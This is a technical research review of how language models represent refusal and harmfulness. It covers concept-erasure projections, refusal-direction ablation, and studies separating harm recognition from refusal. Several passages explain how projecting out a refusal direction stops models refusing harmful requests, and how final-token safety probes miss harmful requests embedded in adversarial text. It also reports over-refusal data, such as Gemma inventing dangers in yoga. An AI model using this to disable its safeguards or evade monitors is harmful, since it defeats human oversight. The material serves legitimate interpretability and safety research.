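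These results undermine amnesic probing, a common method in which a researcher removes a concept and infers from a drop in performance that the model was using it. Kumar and colleagues saw drops in classifiers that did not use the concept. Similarly, if a model judges harm less well after a refusal direction is projected out, the reason may be that the direction also contained information about harm, rather than that the model's judgement depends on refusal. Projecting out a random direction as a control will not reveal this, because a random direction in a large space contains almost none of the harm signal. A better control is to repeat the projection with a refusal direction computed only from harmful prompts.

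### SPLICE

The projection that Holstege and colleagues designed to protect a second, correlated concept is called SPLICE (simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation). Holstege and colleagues renamed it SPLINCE in the published version. If *c* is the covariance of the activations with the label to erase, and *t* is their covariance with the label to keep, the method imposes two constraints on the matrix P:

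P c = 0

P t = t

The constraint on *c* guarantees linear guardedness. The constraint on *t* preserves the covariance with the other label exactly. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least in average squared distance. For two labels with two classes each, the edit is

r(x) = x − c · [kᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)] / [kᵀS⁻¹c]

where k = c − t · (tᵀS⁻¹c) / (tᵀS⁻¹t)

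As before, S is the covariance matrix of the activations and μ is their mean. The formula is the same as LEACE's, except that *k* replaces *c* in the score that determines how far each activation moves. The vector *k* is the part of *c* that *t* does not account for, after correcting for correlations between coordinates. Since kᵀS⁻¹t = 0, the edit does not change *t*.

SPLICE assumes that *c* and *t* do not lie on the same line. If they do, one constraint sends that line to zero while the other preserves it, and the formula divides by zero. A model that refused all harmful prompts and nothing else would put *c* and *t* on the same line.

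The formula still works when *c* and *t* are nearly parallel, but it distorts the activations. In the worked example, where they are 6° apart, SPLICE keeps the whole gap of 1.35 between the harmful and harmless averages, mainly by moving the rare cases a long way. Missed refusals move from (1, 0) to (5.5, 5.0) and over-refusals from (0, 1) to (−4.5, −4.0), while correct refusals end at (0.76, 0.74) and ordinary help at (0.24, 0.26). The projection can stretch a vector by a factor of up to one divided by the sine of the angle between *c* and *t*. That maximum is about 9.5 here, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches zero.

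The protected covariance also contains refusal, because the model refuses most harmful prompts. Suppose a later layer makes the model refuse whenever the component along *b* exceeds 0.5. After the SPLICE edit, the model would refuse every harmful prompt in the example and answer every harmless one. Refusal would be linearly guarded as a label over the whole dataset, yet the refusal mechanism would work better than before. SPLICE suits problems such as gender bias, where the aim is to keep a classifier predicting professions. Removing refusal while keeping harm recognition would instead mean protecting the covariance with harm among prompts of the same refusal status.

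Holstege and colleagues tested the method on short biographies and on WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in stereotypically male or female jobs. There it removed gender with less damage to the main task than earlier methods did.

### Refitted probes and frozen readers

All projections with the same kernel are equivalent for refitted linear classifiers. This theorem holds because a projection makes two activations identical if their difference lies in its kernel, so two projections with the same kernel discard the same differences. The outputs of one are therefore a linear transformation of the outputs of the other, and a classifier without a penalty on its weights can undo this transformation by choosing new weights.

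In the worked example, SPLICE and the orthogonal projection both place the four cases along a line, in the same order and with the same relative spacing. The line and the noise are both 9.5 times larger after SPLICE than after the orthogonal projection, so a refitted harm probe is right about 66% of the time with either method. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues found that refitted linear probes scored within 0.009 of each other after SPLICE and after LEACE.

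A later layer with frozen weights can't be refitted after the edit. Suppose such a layer treats a prompt as harmful if its component along *a* exceeds 0.6. Ignoring noise, it classifies all four cases correctly before the edit. After the orthogonal projection, it misses every harmful prompt, because the component is 0.06 for correct refusals and 0.55 for missed refusals. Measuring the edit from the average activation instead of from zero raises the component for correct refusals only to 0.53, so the layer still misses them. After SPLICE, the component is 0.76, and the layer again classifies all four cases correctly.

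In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 7B and, without retraining it, measured how well it predicted text. Its loss was 0.69 bits per byte both without an edit and after removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The loss rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL (spectral attribute removal), an earlier method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates. Both methods erase the linear part-of-speech signal, but SAL does more damage to other information. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

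Refitted probes cannot show which of several edits with the same kernel damages a model least. An experiment on refusal therefore also has to measure the frozen model's own judgements of harm, and it has to erase the same direction in more than one way before attributing a loss in those judgements to the removal of refusal itself.

### What the prompts have to contain

An experiment that separates harm from refusal needs prompts from all four cases. If each case has the same number of prompts, the two labels are uncorrelated, and the simple differences in means give *a* and *b*. If the numbers are unequal, researchers can compute the refusal direction separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

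These estimates are noisy when some cases are rare. If a model refuses 95% of 1,000 harmful prompts, only 50 answered prompts remain for comparison. He and colleagues required at least 50 examples in every case, but even about 100 proved few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. Their method for erasing the tube within each diagnosis relied on about 100 images of patients who had a tube but no collapsed lung. In the group without a collapsed lung, a linear classifier detected the tube slightly better after this method (AUROC 0.651) than after ordinary LEACE (0.608).

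The prompts also need matching topics. Suppose a model refuses harmful questions about weapons and answers harmful questions about fraud. Comparing refused with answered prompts would then give *b* plus the difference between weapons and fraud, and projecting out the result would damage the model's knowledge of both. Each topic should therefore include harmful and harmless prompts, with some of each refused and some answered. Pairs that differ only slightly in wording, like those in XSTest, help compare harmful with harmless prompts, but a model may refuse or answer both prompts in a pair.

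Differences in severity can also mix harm into the estimated refusal direction, even when every prompt in the comparison is labeled harmful, because models may answer the prompts they represent as milder. If the answered prompts contain only 0.6*a* on average, while the refused ones contain the full *a*, the comparison gives *b* + 0.4*a* instead of *b*.

Evaluation should report each of the four cases separately. Kumar and colleagues propose scoring a classifier on the examples where the usual correlation fails, relative to a classifier that could not learn from the correlation. For harm, those examples are missed refusals and over-refusals, and a suitable comparison is a harm probe trained only on prompts the model answered. In the worked example, a harm probe that actually detected refusal would be 95% accurate overall but wrong on every missed refusal and over-refusal.

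## How many directions refusal occupies

Projecting out a subspace removes a function completely only if the subspace covers every direction the function uses. Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction mediates refusal. They tested this on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

They used "mediates" to mean that the direction affected refusal in two ways. A model that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer after they removed the direction from its activations. When they added the direction, the model refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

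So one direction is enough to turn refusal down or up in these models. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof, which leaves open whether other directions would also work. The yoga answer invents a danger, which suggests that their direction represents some information about harm as well as refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues did not compare averages. They used optimisation to search for directions that raise refusal when added and lower it when removed, while leaving the answers to harmless prompts alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

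r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are perpendicular unit vectors and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. It includes b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂.

Every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the weakest of 256 directions sampled from each cone had less effect on refusal. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

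A cone can exist even if the model has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal whenever the components along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 1, and a harmful request has 0.6 along each. The sum is 1.2, so the model refuses. Removing b₁ leaves 0.6, and the model answers. Removing b₂ has the same effect, and removing the direction halfway between them leaves 0. Removing any direction in the cone leaves a sum of at most 0.6, and adding enough of any direction in the cone pushes the sum above 1. Infinitely many directions can therefore prevent refusal when removed and trigger it when added, although refusal depends only on the sum. Adding or removing b₁ − b₂ doesn't change the sum, so the effective directions fill a cone and not the whole plane.

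Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether their directions act separately, using a criterion they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one doesn't change how strongly the activations express the other. Perpendicular directions fail it when a later layer mixes them. For example, suppose an activation has a component of 1 along *u* and 0.2 along a perpendicular direction *v*, and the next layer adds any positive *u* component to the *v* component. The *v* component normally rises to 1.2, but it stays at 0.2 if a researcher has projected out *u*.

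Wollschläger and colleagues penalised such interactions during the search, which yielded several directions that nearly met the criterion. Each affected refusal more than a random direction did, though the effect shrank with each further direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together affected refusal more than removing one. The researchers conclude that multiple independent mechanisms drive refusal.

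The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because in the example with the sum, removing both b₁ and b₂ also has a larger effect than removing only one. The results support several separate contributions to refusal, but a single later step could still add them up. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they optimised every direction for the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

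### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for example because they leave out necessary information or ask for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed the difference in mean activations between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless prompts.

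In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with hate speech and help with crimes the closest pair. Directions from separate samples of prompts in the same category typically had cosines of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. Topic may explain some of them, because prompts in a category share a subject and form as well as a reason for refusal, and a difference in means reflects all three.

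Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse. At a high strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one shared control knob. But when a model refuses almost everything, differences between the directions are hard to detect. At a lower strength, the refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, while the rate on prompts that should be refused stayed between 91% and 99%.

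The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals in a sample of 25 prompts mentioned its limits as an AI. With a direction from general safety prompts, they all mentioned harm or ethics. The pattern was less clear in Llama-3-8B, where most of the directions produced mainly safety language.

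Removing a direction separated the categories more sharply. Joad and colleagues projected a direction computed from safety refusals out of Gemma's activations, then tested prompts that Gemma had previously refused. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four categories about missing information, missing capabilities or treating the model as a person, but at most 15% in the other seven categories.

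Joad and colleagues looked for a shared component using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features ranked in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. On this account, the directions differ because they combine mostly the same features in different proportions.

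That overlap probably overstates how much the categories share. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that a comparable autoencoder for the same model has only about 91 features active at a time, so a list of 1,000 features is likely to include many that barely distinguish refusals from answers. Directions computed from a mixture of all 11 categories also lowered refusal across categories, which suggests a shared component, but the size of the effect was unstable. In Qwen-7B, they eliminated between 17% and 64% of refusals across five random draws of prompts.

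In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang and Miehling (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions a subspace needs to control that behaviour reliably. For safety refusals, they found that one dimension was enough and that several distinct directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough.

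### Refusing harm and refusing to discuss itself

Khindkar and Povarova looked more closely at two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT: refusals of harmful requests and refusals of questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They trained one support vector machine to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and another to do the same for self-reference prompts. The two directions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75°. The harmful-prompt direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts, and the self-reference direction had a cosine of 0.24 with it.

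They then switched off the 250 autoencoder features most associated with each kind of prompt.

| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Switching off random features changed nothing. However, the classifier's 35% figure is misleading because the classifier looked for characteristic refusal phrases. A language model judge classed 65% of the original answers to self-reference questions as formal refusals and 35% as deflections. After the edit, it classed 40% as refusals and 50% as deflections, so Gemma still avoided the question 90% of the time, and most of the change was in the wording.

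The wording of Gemma's refusals also changed when Khindkar and Povarova added the difference in means for harmful prompts to the activations for self-reference questions. Gemma still refused, but its refusals now mentioned harm. Phrases from a list that included "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 with random directions of matched size. The reverse edit had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "language model" in refusals of harmful requests from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

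Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to only ten prompts per category. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, many different directions can perfectly separate any two groups of ten, so the exact angle of 75° is hard to interpret. The list of harm phrases also included "I cannot provide", so part of the increase came from more formulaic refusals.

The direction found also depends on the method used to find it. The two directions with a cosine of 0.68 both separate harmful from ordinary prompts, and they differ because one comes from a support vector machine and the other from a difference in means. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of only 0.46 between a probe and a difference in means, both computed to separate refusals from wrong answers. The difference in means is the vector *c* from the erasure formulas, while the probe approximates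 S⁻¹*c*, which corrects for the covariance of the activations. Two studies can therefore report different refusal directions without having found two kinds of refusal.

Comparing directions at a single layer can also mislead. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the one for English. The direction for Bashkir had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one at the layer used for English, but the refusal signal for Bashkir peaked in much later layers.

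### The geometry of over-refusal

In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for over-refusal and correct refusal appear to overlap only partly. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested the model on harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The activations clustered by task, and over-refused prompts stayed close to answered prompts from the same task. The direction from answered to over-refused prompts differed between tasks, and the average of these directions had a cosine of 0.41 with the general refusal direction. Removing the general direction lowered correct refusals by 45 percentage points and over-refusals by 30.

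The result is weaker in other models. Maskey and colleagues used a larger set of 12 tasks and measured how much of the per-task directions a single best direction could capture.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Gemma-3-4B, the cosine between the two average directions was 0.90.

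The cosine should be below 1 even if the model has only one refusal signal, because the general direction combines harm with refusal and the over-refusal direction does not. If harm and refusal were perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine would be 0.71. The cosine on Llama is lower, at 0.41, but this comparison can't isolate refusal.

In Gemma-2-9B-IT, Joad and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting activations on answered prompts from activations on refused ones, first using only harmful prompts and then only harmless ones. The two directions should match if harm and refusal have simple additive effects on activations, but their cosine similarity was 0.28. Repeated estimates of the same direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 for harmful prompts and 0.77 for harmless ones, so noise explains only part of the gap. The refused and answered prompts may also have differed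 in topic or severity, which would lower the similarity. Even so, the result suggests that projecting out one refusal direction in this model would not cleanly remove both correct refusal and over-refusal.

### Why training might produce few dimensions

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces the low dimension of refusal to the way refusals begin. Developers train models on harmful prompts paired with refusals, many of which open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". For the first token of the reply, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

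g = W p − w_r

Here w_r is the output vector of the refusal's first token, and W p is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for those tokens. Training tends to move activations against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", w_r is the same for every prompt, whether it is about weapons or fraud. The model then learns to move the activations for all these prompts in roughly the same direction.

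Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if all the rows of the matrix lie along one line, and 3 if they spread equally over three perpendicular directions. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals start with "I", and 8 if the refusals are split equally among eight first tokens.

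In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, Labunets subtracted the average harmless activation from the activations for 60 harmful prompts. The result had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The activation changes produced by simulated training steps towards refusals had a similar stable rank. On average, these steps moved the activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards other replies moved them the opposite way. The model rarely refused before its chat training, and it had a working refusal direction after the first stage of that training.

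Labunets tested the explanation more directly by fine-tuning copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens, and comparing the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. Copies trained with more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced their refusals less.

This is good evidence that openings affect the geometry of refusal, but it comes from one model with 1 billion parameters. A strong harm signal shared by all the harmful prompts could also have brought the original model's stable rank closer to 1, because the calculation compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. If Labunets is right, refusals outside safety may need more dimensions because they begin in more varied ways, such as "I'm just a text-based AI" or "I can't understand what you're saying". That would fit the results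 of Wang and Miehling, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Whether "one" and "many" conflict

Most of these findings are compatible because the researchers counted different things. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses harmful requests, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that many other directions also work. The layer that reads a sum, in the example, has both properties.

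Distinguishing kinds of refusal can take more dimensions than distinguishing refusals from answers. By the guardedness theorem, the label "refused" takes up only one dimension for linear classifiers at a given layer and token, because it has two classes. A label with 12 classes, one for answered prompts and one for each of Joad and colleagues' 11 categories, could take up 11 dimensions. Linear classifiers could still tell many of the categories apart after the single "refused" dimension was removed.

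The cones do rule out the stronger claim that the refusal direction is unique, and Gemma's remaining refusals of incomplete and unanswerable requests count against the stronger claim that this direction controls every kind of refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested removing the direction only on harmful instructions, so those refusals limit the scope of their result without contradicting it.

Researchers testing harm recognition therefore have to choose how many directions to project out. Projecting out one direction may stop the model from refusing harmful requests but leave other refusal-related signals that a probe for harm could pick up. Projecting out a larger subspace removes more of those signals, but if the extra directions come from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, it is also likely to remove more of the harm signal.

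## Evidence that harmfulness is encoded apart from refusal

Projecting out refusal while keeping harm recognition makes sense only if a model has a harm signal distinct from its refusal signal. The most direct evidence for such a signal comes from Zhao et al. (NeurIPS 2025). They collected harmful prompts that the model accepted and harmless prompts that it refused, found where harm and refusal each appear in the activations, and then tried to change one without changing the other.

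### Clustering at two token positions

Zhao and colleagues studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They sorted instructions without adversarial wording into correct refusals, ordinary help, missed refusals and over-refusals. They used the first two groups as reference clusters and tested which one the missed refusals and over-refusals were closer to.

Missed refusals are harmful prompts that the model answers, and over-refusals are harmless prompts that it refuses. If a token position encodes harm, its activations for missed refusals should lie near those for harmful prompts the model refuses, and its activations for over-refusals should lie near those for harmless prompts it answers. If the position encodes refusal, these pairings should be swapped.

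Both patterns appeared, at different tokens. At the last token of the instruction, the prompts clustered by harm. At the last template token, they clustered by what the model went on to do. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions with a score that compares an activation *x* with the two clusters:

s(x) = similarity of x to correct refusals − similarity of x to ordinary help

Similarity here means cosine similarity. If a position encodes harm, missed refusals should score high there and over-refusals should score low. Only the last instruction token showed both patterns in all the models.

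The over-refusals are the more informative group at that token, since missed refusals could lie near correct refusals just because both mention weapons or fraud. Models often over-refuse harmless prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones, as in the question about killing a Python process. Those prompts lay with the harmless ones, whereas a signal that tracked only vocabulary would have put them with the harmful ones.

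Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the result at the template token. The model might refuse harmless prompts because it misclassifies them as harmful, and answer harmful prompts because it misclassifies them as harmless. The activations would then cluster by the model's classification of harm, which would look exactly like clustering by refusal. That classification could have changed while the model processed the template. Clustering can't distinguish the two explanations, so Zhao and colleagues next changed the activations and observed the output.

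### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered prompts at the last template token. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2.

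That number is weak evidence by itself, since the two directions come from different positions as well as different concepts. Llorente-Saguer found that even directions for harm alone were far apart when he read the prompt in different ways.

Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, didn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal at first. Adding either direction on harmless prompts made the models refuse. This is expected, because a model should refuse both when it represents a request as harmful and when an edit pushes it straight towards refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different responses.

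Each prompt in the reply inversion task states what a user wants, such as to make a cake, and asks whether the request could cause harm. It tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that recognises harm should therefore answer "Certainly", whereas a tendency to refuse would make "No" more likely. The table gives two worked examples.

| What the user wants | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness component | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
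|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

When the user wants a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model assesses the request, while the refusal direction makes it produce words that express refusal.

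The first half of that conclusion is well supported, because a direction that merely caused refusals would not produce "Certainly". The second half is less secure. The answer about the cake was already "No", so a strong push towards that word could hide a rise in assessed harm. The answer about the bomb became "No", which is false, but we can't tell from the output alone whether the edit forced the word or lowered the assessed harm.

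Asking the model whether the bomb request is *safe* would distinguish two explanations. If the refusal direction only favours the answer "No", the model should answer "No". If the direction lowers the model's assessment of harm, it should answer "Yes".

### Declining, or producing the word "No"

A reader of the researchers' online summary made a similar point. In the ordinary steering experiments, a reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry", but in the inversion task it counted if the model answered "No". Answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction mostly produces "No" in the inversion task, it has failed to cause a true refusal, which might undermine the claim that it mediates refusal at all.

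The researchers confirmed that the inversion figure counts "No" answers. They said the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, because the direction makes the model produce words that express refusal, and the context determines which words. They left open whether models represent the general idea of declining or whether refusal in a model amounts to producing such words. When the reader also asked what would happen if the prompt did not dictate the two possible answers, they expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something close to "No".

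This narrow reading of refusal agrees with Labunets's account, in which refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its reply. It also makes the separation from harm less surprising, since there is no obvious reason for a network to store its assessment of a request together with a preference for certain opening words. If models represent a decision to decline separately from its wording, the inversion task doesn't test whether that decision is encoded separately from harm.

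### Geometry across layers and during the reply

*HARC*, published in July 2026, compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of a model. It computed both from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, taking the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and the refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are close at mid-depth and become nearly orthogonal in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine is between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle.

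The paper's comparison of five model families ranks Llama and Gemma as the most clearly separated on the prompt side and Mistral and Qwen as the most entangled. Qwen's ranking is hard to reconcile with its low cosines elsewhere in the paper.

The two directions are computed from the same prompts and differ only in the token position used. In the late layers, an activation mostly serves to predict the next token. That token is a fixed template marker after the last instruction token, whatever the request was, but the first word of the reply after the last template token. The two directions might therefore diverge in late layers for reasons unrelated to harm. Computing a direction for an unrelated contrast, such as cooking prompts minus travel prompts, at the same two positions would show how much divergence to expect.

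*HARC* also measured activations while the model was replying, averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply:

harm during the reply = harmful replies − harmless replies

refusal during the reply = refusals − harmful replies

Llama normally refuses harmful requests, so the harmful replies came from a copy with its refusal suppressed. In Llama's late layers, the harm direction during the reply resembled the harm direction from the prompt, and the two refusal directions also resembled each other.

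For some adversarial prompts that had obtained harmful answers, the activations at the end of the instruction showed no sign of harm, but the harm component rose once the model was writing its answer. The rise was only moderate for one kind of prompt. *HARC* concludes that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it.

By then, however, the harmful text is part of the model's input, and a separate classifier given the reply might also flag it. The finding is evidence that the model detects harm in a text, but not that it had detected harm in the request.

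The separation from refusal is also less clear during the reply. In the late layer that *HARC* compares across models, the cosine between the two reply directions is 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. The average for harmful replies is added in one direction's formula and subtracted in the other's, so the cosine would be −0.5 if the averages for harmless replies, harmful replies and refusals were all equally far apart. Qwen's cosine of 0.69 means that its harmful replies lie roughly between harmless replies and refusals, so its harm signal during a reply could partly be a weak refusal signal.

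### One kind of harm or many

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one risk category to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. For projection, a single direction might therefore capture most refusals of harmful requests but only some kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this difference could also explain why training a model to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes weakens its safety in others. Fine-tuning may alter a refusal signal that all the areas share and leave the more specific harm signals unchanged. They have not tested this explanation.

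A study of 55 finer categories, including employment scams, racial hate and data theft, points the other way. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained one linear probe per category on Llama-3.1-8B. They read the output of each layer's attention step and treated the weights of each probe as a direction. The probes had an average accuracy of about 90% on held-out data. Shah and colleagues then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions fill, using the effective rank, which is the smallest number *m* for which

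(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

The σ's are the singular values, in descending order, of the matrix of the 55 directions. The effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last.

In a simple model, this result would mean that the directions are nearly parallel. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a part shared by all 55 and an individual part, and that the individual parts are equally long and at right angles to one another and to the shared part. For one dimension to hold 95% of the total, the shared part must be about 4.3 times as long as each individual part. Any two directions, such as the probes for scams and racial hate, would then have a cosine of about 0.95.

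A general concept of harm in the model could explain this, but so could an artefact shared by the probes. Shah and colleagues used only ten prompts per category and took their ten harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Any difference in format, length or style between the harmful and harmless prompts would affect all 55 directions.

Several of their other results also support the artefact explanation. When they grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm about as well as chance would (average agreement was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The words that triggered the probes most strongly included "the", "Halifax" and "Fairfield", and a probe for weapons shared nine of its top ten words with a probe for data theft. The probes' average accuracy fell to 65% on unfamiliar data, which consisted of harmful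 requests from another collection and school mathematics problems.

Shah and colleagues also projected out each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes averaged 87%, hardly worse than the first ones. Removing a probe's weights doesn't make the class means equal, so the guardedness theorem gives no reason to expect the new probes to fail. Projecting out all 55 directions in selected layers barely changed the share of safe replies to harmful prompts (89% before, 91% after), so Llama's safe behaviour evidently didn't depend on those directions.

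The experiment supports the claim that the information distinguishing these prompts from everyday instructions is spread over more than one direction. The low rank does not confirm that there is a single concept of harm, or refute the finding that harm varies by category.

### Latent Guard

If a model's activations encode harmfulness even when the model doesn't refuse, a classifier that uses them should detect harmful prompts well. Zhao and colleagues built such a classifier, Latent Guard, which labels a prompt by whether its activation belongs to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model fine-tuned to label unsafe text.

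The largest reported difference between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 was on prompts that use persuasion to obtain harmful answers. Latent Guard, using Qwen2's activations, classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard's performance on the other kinds of adversarial prompt as comparable or better. It was also good at identifying over-refused prompts as harmless, and it kept working after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

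These numbers show that Qwen2's activations contained information that Llama Guard 3 had failed to extract from the prompts. Determining whether that information was about harm, or about something that usually accompanies harm, requires tests that vary the two separately.

### Sentence patterns and trigger words

Some probes have done badly on such tests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, using the last token's activation in the last layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they flagged between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from two datasets not used in training, depending on the model and the training data.

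High accuracy on familiar datasets was easy to get. A naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, with no access to a language model's activations, scored between 84% and 100% on them.

Wang and colleagues then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence pattern, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these rewrites as harmful, depending on the model and datasets. When the researchers rephrased the rewrites to break the original pattern, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which only sound dangerous.

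A probe learns whatever feature most easily separates its training examples. In these datasets, sentence pattern separated them, so the probes could classify them without detecting harm. Their failure shows that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a model encodes the harmfulness of a request. The activations could still contain a harm signal that these probes did not have to use.

The clustering experiment of Zhao and colleagues is less likely to confound harmfulness with sensitive wording, because its harmless prompts include over-refused ones that also contain such wording. *HARC*, by contrast, took its harmful and harmless prompts from unrelated datasets, so any difference in format between them becomes part of its harmfulness direction. Using the last instruction token adds another risk, because its activation also represents the token itself. If the harmful prompts tended to end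 in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark, the difference in means would include a direction for punctuation.

Some detectors built on a model's internal representations generalise badly, but *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, 2026) reports that SIREN, another such detector, transfers better to unfamiliar benchmarks than guard models that generate their verdicts as text.

### What a probe misses at the final token

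Some systems monitor a model by reading a single activation at the end of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) evaluated such probes on three models. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested on new harmful requests, the same requests embedded in adversarial text, and harmless XSTest prompts.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
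|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Embedded harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

A lower threshold would catch more of the embedded requests but would also flag more harmless prompts. Giving the probe a larger internal layer didn't reliably help, and in OLMo3 it made detection worse.

The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest a reason for both kinds of error in the table. Models mostly refuse harmful plain prompts and answer harmless ones, so probes reading the end of the prompt could have learned to detect the coming refusal instead of harm. This explanation remains untested because Doda sorted the prompts by harm and not by the model's response.

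Doda ran the same probes at every token of the prompts they had missed. He could locate the original harmful request inside the surrounding text in 87 prompts for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo3. In all of these prompts, the probe fired at the request, but its score had dropped by the final token.

The probe's highest score over all the tokens also exceeded the threshold in every harmless XSTest prompt. A high score somewhere in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of harm, and it doesn't show that the model encoded the harm and then lost it.

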